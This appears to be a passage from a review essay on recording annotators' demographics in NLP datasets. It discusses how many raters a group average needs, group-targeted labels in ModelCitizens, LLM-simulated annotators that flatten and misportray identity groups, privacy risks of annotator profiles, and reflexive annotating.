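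An inferred profile can also be wrong. Several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and the model was prompted with the instruction "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." To check that the profiles make sense to a reader, Sorensen and colleagues gave another model two profiles and two sets of predictions, and it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. This shows that the predictions follow from the words of the profile, but not that the person holds those values.

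Annotators can read and correct a written profile of themselves, which they can't do with an embedding. But their corrections might make the predictions less accurate if their labels don't follow the values they endorse.

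## Representing a group without predicting its members

Researchers can have good reasons to record annotators' demographics even if they never use them to predict a label. They may want to recruit a varied pool, check whose judgements a dataset contains, or give more weight to the people a text targets. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The people a system affects should have a say in the labels that shape it.
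2. Groups' average labels differ on some texts, and nobody knows in advance on which.
3. Annotation projects don't represent groups fairly by default.
4. Nobody can find or correct an imbalance without knowing who the annotators are.

The first premise is moral, and it doesn't specify whose views should count most. In their 2024 review, Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, which counts everyone equally, to "expert-driven" labelling. All members' views matter when a community sets its own norms, but people with no medical training shouldn't label medical data. Giving extra weight to the people a text targets treats their experience as a form of expertise.

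The second premise needs only the claim of group difference, which has good support on some tasks.

For the third premise, Fleisig and colleagues cite 2016 survey data showing that US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, were younger and more often White than the population. Aggregating labels may make this imbalance worse. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared 1,481 people's sentiment labels with the majority vote. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators.

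That gap is weak evidence. The significance test uses 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of annotators, so it may count some people more than once. With one observation per person and the same averages, the difference would probably not be significant. The gap is also small compared with the variation within each group, which has a standard deviation of about 0.26. If one White and one Black annotator were picked at random, the White annotator would agree more with the majority only about 55% of the time. Almost a third of all annotators had a kappa below 0.3, so the majority vote represents many individuals poorly, whatever their race.

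The fourth premise is hard to dispute. The argument, like jury selection in Jury Learning, does not require members of a group to label alike. But the annotators from each group must be a fair and large enough sample of that group. One annotator would be enough if everyone in the group labelled alike, and the more their labels differ, the more annotators a project needs.

Recruitment can address part of this. Pei and Jurgens, for example, matched POPQUORN's annotators to the US population. If the pool is fixed, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes copying labels from underrepresented groups until the proportions match the population's. If a group makes up 14% of the population but 7% of the annotators, each member's labels would count twice. This corrects the overall average, but the group's average still comes from the same few people.

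### How many people a group average needs

Suppose two groups rate one comment from 1 to 5, the variance within each group is 1, and $n$ people from each group rate it. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With four people per group, this is about 0.71. The table shows what that means if the true gap is 0.5, which is larger than most demographic differences in POPQUORN.

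| People per group | Standard error | Chance that the groups appear in the wrong order | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 24% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 13% | 20% |
| 63 | 0.18 | Under 1% | 80% |
| 200 | 0.10 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

With four people per group, the groups would come out in the wrong order on about a quarter of such comments. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 200 people per group. Doing this for five groups and 1,000 comments would take a million labels, almost twice as many as in the toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues.

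Existing datasets have far fewer raters per group than this. GRASP (Prabhakaran et al.) reports that the design of D3CODE guarantees only three raters per region for each comment. Finding 200 members of a group that makes up 10% of annotators would take 2,000 randomly chosen raters per comment, so recruiting by group is much cheaper.

One way to manage with fewer people is to assume that a group's members are alike. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate "true" label for each group while filtering out careless answers. It assumes that every member who is paying attention gives the group's one correct label. This assumption is even stronger than interchangeability, because it leaves no room for genuine disagreement within a group. Ivey and colleagues call it a simplification and say that real data probably varies more.

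Their simulations build in the assumption. Five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's true labels with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but it took more than 15 when the minority made up 10%. Both cases average about 1.5 minority labels per item, which is enough only because any attentive member of the minority gives the same answer.

On real POPQUORN data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the distribution of new annotators' politeness labels better than the alternatives did. The difference was not significant for offensiveness.

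### Averages over many texts

A project needs far fewer labels per text to find out whether groups differ *across a dataset*. Suppose $N$ people from each group rate $m$ comments each, and a share $\rho$ of the variance within groups comes from lasting differences in strictness. The standard error of the overall gap is then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)}$$

If each group gives four labels to each of 1,000 comments, and each person labels 50 comments, each group has 80 people. With the earlier estimate of $\rho = 0.24$, the standard error is 0.08. Four labels per group are more than enough for an overall comparison but far too few for a single comment.

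The number of people limits the precision, as in the POPQUORN regressions. Treating the 4,000 labels from each group as independent would understate the standard error at 0.02. The same issue arises when researchers use human labels to compare two models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that a comparison of average errors needed at least 25 raters, even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters for DICES from 40 to 100.

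An overall average can hide a gap on a small share of texts, so averaging over one topic is a useful compromise. If 50 of the 1,000 comments are about immigration, each person rates two or three of them, and the standard error for that topic is about 0.12. That is precise enough to detect a half-point gap between the groups on immigration, but the topic average doesn't show what either group thinks of any particular comment.

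### A few people as spokespeople

Giving weight to the people a text targets usually means judging single texts, where there are the fewest ratings. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts for *ModelCitizens*. The posts were about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post received about three ratings from members of the group it mentions and three from other people. They treat the members' score as the correct answer.

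Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. This does not necessarily reflect a large group difference, because two sets of three people will often disagree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. If all six raters came from one population with that much agreement, two random sets of three would disagree on roughly a quarter of the posts.

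The ratings pooled over many posts are better evidence of a difference. Outsiders rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, and rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian people did.

Suvarna and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on different sets of labels and tested it against members' scores on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% when the model was trained on members' labels, 74.9% with everyone's labels combined, and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. The first two results differ by only two posts, so there is almost no reason here to prefer members' labels to a pool that is half members' labels.

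Three people are also too few to represent a divided group reliably. If 60% of a group finds a post toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen members will label it "not toxic" 35% of the time. With 63 members, this falls to about 5%, but the label still leaves out the views of the other 40% of the group. Majority voting within a group therefore repeats, on a smaller scale, the problem that led researchers to separate the groups. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a group's score can't capture the range of views within it.

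Publishing the spread of labels and the number of annotators would help, as would using a group's labels to flag texts for review rather than to decide their final labels. In their 2023 study, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending a comment to human moderators when the predicted rating of the targeted group differs from the majority's. Recruiting more members of the group could also help, though the 2024 review warns that it can burden minorities with extra work, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve them any better.

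### Simulated members

Hiring hundreds of annotators per group is expensive, so a project might use a language model to simulate their labels. Naming a minority group in the prompt can make the model's labels less like that group's, and the simulated labels may also vary less than those of the group's real members.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each question, they collected about 100 written answers from people with each identity, and had other people answer as they imagined someone with that identity would. They then prompted four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the same perspective. The experiments ran in July and August 2023.

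The researchers used six measures to compare four models' answers with those of real members and with outsiders' imitations. This gave 24 comparisons per identity for answers about what it is like to have that identity in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

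The researchers did not find this problem on their annotation tasks, which included judging whether messages were toxic. On those tasks, members' answers, outsiders' imitations and the models' answers for different identities were all fairly similar. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about simulated interviews than about simulated toxicity labels.

Flattening was more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this, because the text became incoherent before it became as varied as people's answers.

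The comparison itself produces some flattening, because the 100 human answers came from 100 different people and the model's came from one short prompt. More detailed and varied descriptions might reduce it. On a separate set of questions, three of the four models gave their widest range of answers when prompted with random personas of at least five sentences.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect the problems to persist in newer models, because online text rarely records its author's identity and training rewards likely answers. The argument is plausible, but it needs testing on current models, which are far more capable. It also applies only to replacing annotators with models and, if anything, strengthens the case for recruiting human annotators.

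### What fixed categories miss

An annotator pool can match the population on every recorded attribute and still be unbalanced in ways that matter for the task. The 2024 review by Fleisig and colleagues describes Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors because some Spanish translations of the category names covered slightly different objects from the English words. Balancing the pool by age, race and gender would not have revealed this difference.

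Annotators' beliefs about what a label is for can also affect how they label. The review cites an experiment in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. It recommends telling annotators how developers will use their labels, and thinking about likely causes of disagreement before labelling starts and recording them. This is good advice, but it works only for causes that someone thinks of in advance.

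### Profiles that identify people

Checking whose judgements a dataset contains is easiest if its creators publish each person's labels and demographics. In their 2021 paper, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz distinguish four levels of detail that a dataset can include:

- one aggregated label per item
- the distribution of labels per item
- each annotator's labels, without personal information
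- each annotator's labels and demographics

They urge creators to publish individual labels, preferably anonymously, and to add demographics "when viable to do so responsibly". They don't test how easily someone could identify annotators from such data. But if a model can use four ordinary attributes as an annotator ID, those attributes could also help someone who knows an annotator recognise them. That person would then learn how the annotator judged every text, including texts about religion or sexuality.

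The risk is greatest for small minorities, the groups that the representation argument gives the most reason to include. In *ETHICS WHITEPAPER*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) warn that identifying people in supposedly anonymous data can endanger them, and that some communities, such as queer people, may not be safe in labelled datasets at all.

Representing a group doesn't require its members' full profiles, unlike predicting individual labels. Dataset creators could publish each group's average label for each text with the number of annotators behind it, and withhold averages that come from only a few people. Collecting fewer attributes would also help. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that a model given only annotators' race, social media use and opinion of toxic content did about as well as one given their full demographics.

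### Asking annotators what shaped a judgement

One proposed response to the problem of fixed categories is to let annotators say which parts of their background mattered. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this reflexive annotating in *Label from Somewhere*. They tried it with 30 crowd workers and later interviewed five of them.

The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for skincare. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with one or more parts of their identity, and explained the connection. They could add their own tags to the list provided.

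The part of someone's identity that bore on their judgement often changed with the text. One Black woman connected her judgement of the job advertisement to her gender and her judgement of the skincare advertisement to her ethnicity. Others relied on imagination instead of experience. A man who had never faced discrimination in hiring said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. An ordinary demographic record would not show which part of a person's identity mattered for a given text, or whether they were imagining someone else's experience.

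The tags could be misleading, however. One woman explained that the skincare advertisement might exclude people with lower incomes, but tagged the passage with her gender. Some workers wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to put in more effort. Others found it painful to recall past discrimination or awkward to acknowledge their own privilege.

The study also can't show that the identities people named influenced their ratings. Participants answered questions about their ethnicity and gender before seeing the texts, which may have made them think about these identities. They were then asked how identity had shaped their judgement after they had already made it. A comparison group that rated the texts without these questions would show whether the questions changed the ratings.

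Reflexive annotating worsens two of the earlier problems, privacy and cost. Personal accounts reveal more than a list of attributes, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone could combine details to identify a worker. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which comes to about £2.40 for each text a worker annotated. At that rate, having 200 people from a group annotate one text would cost £480. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.
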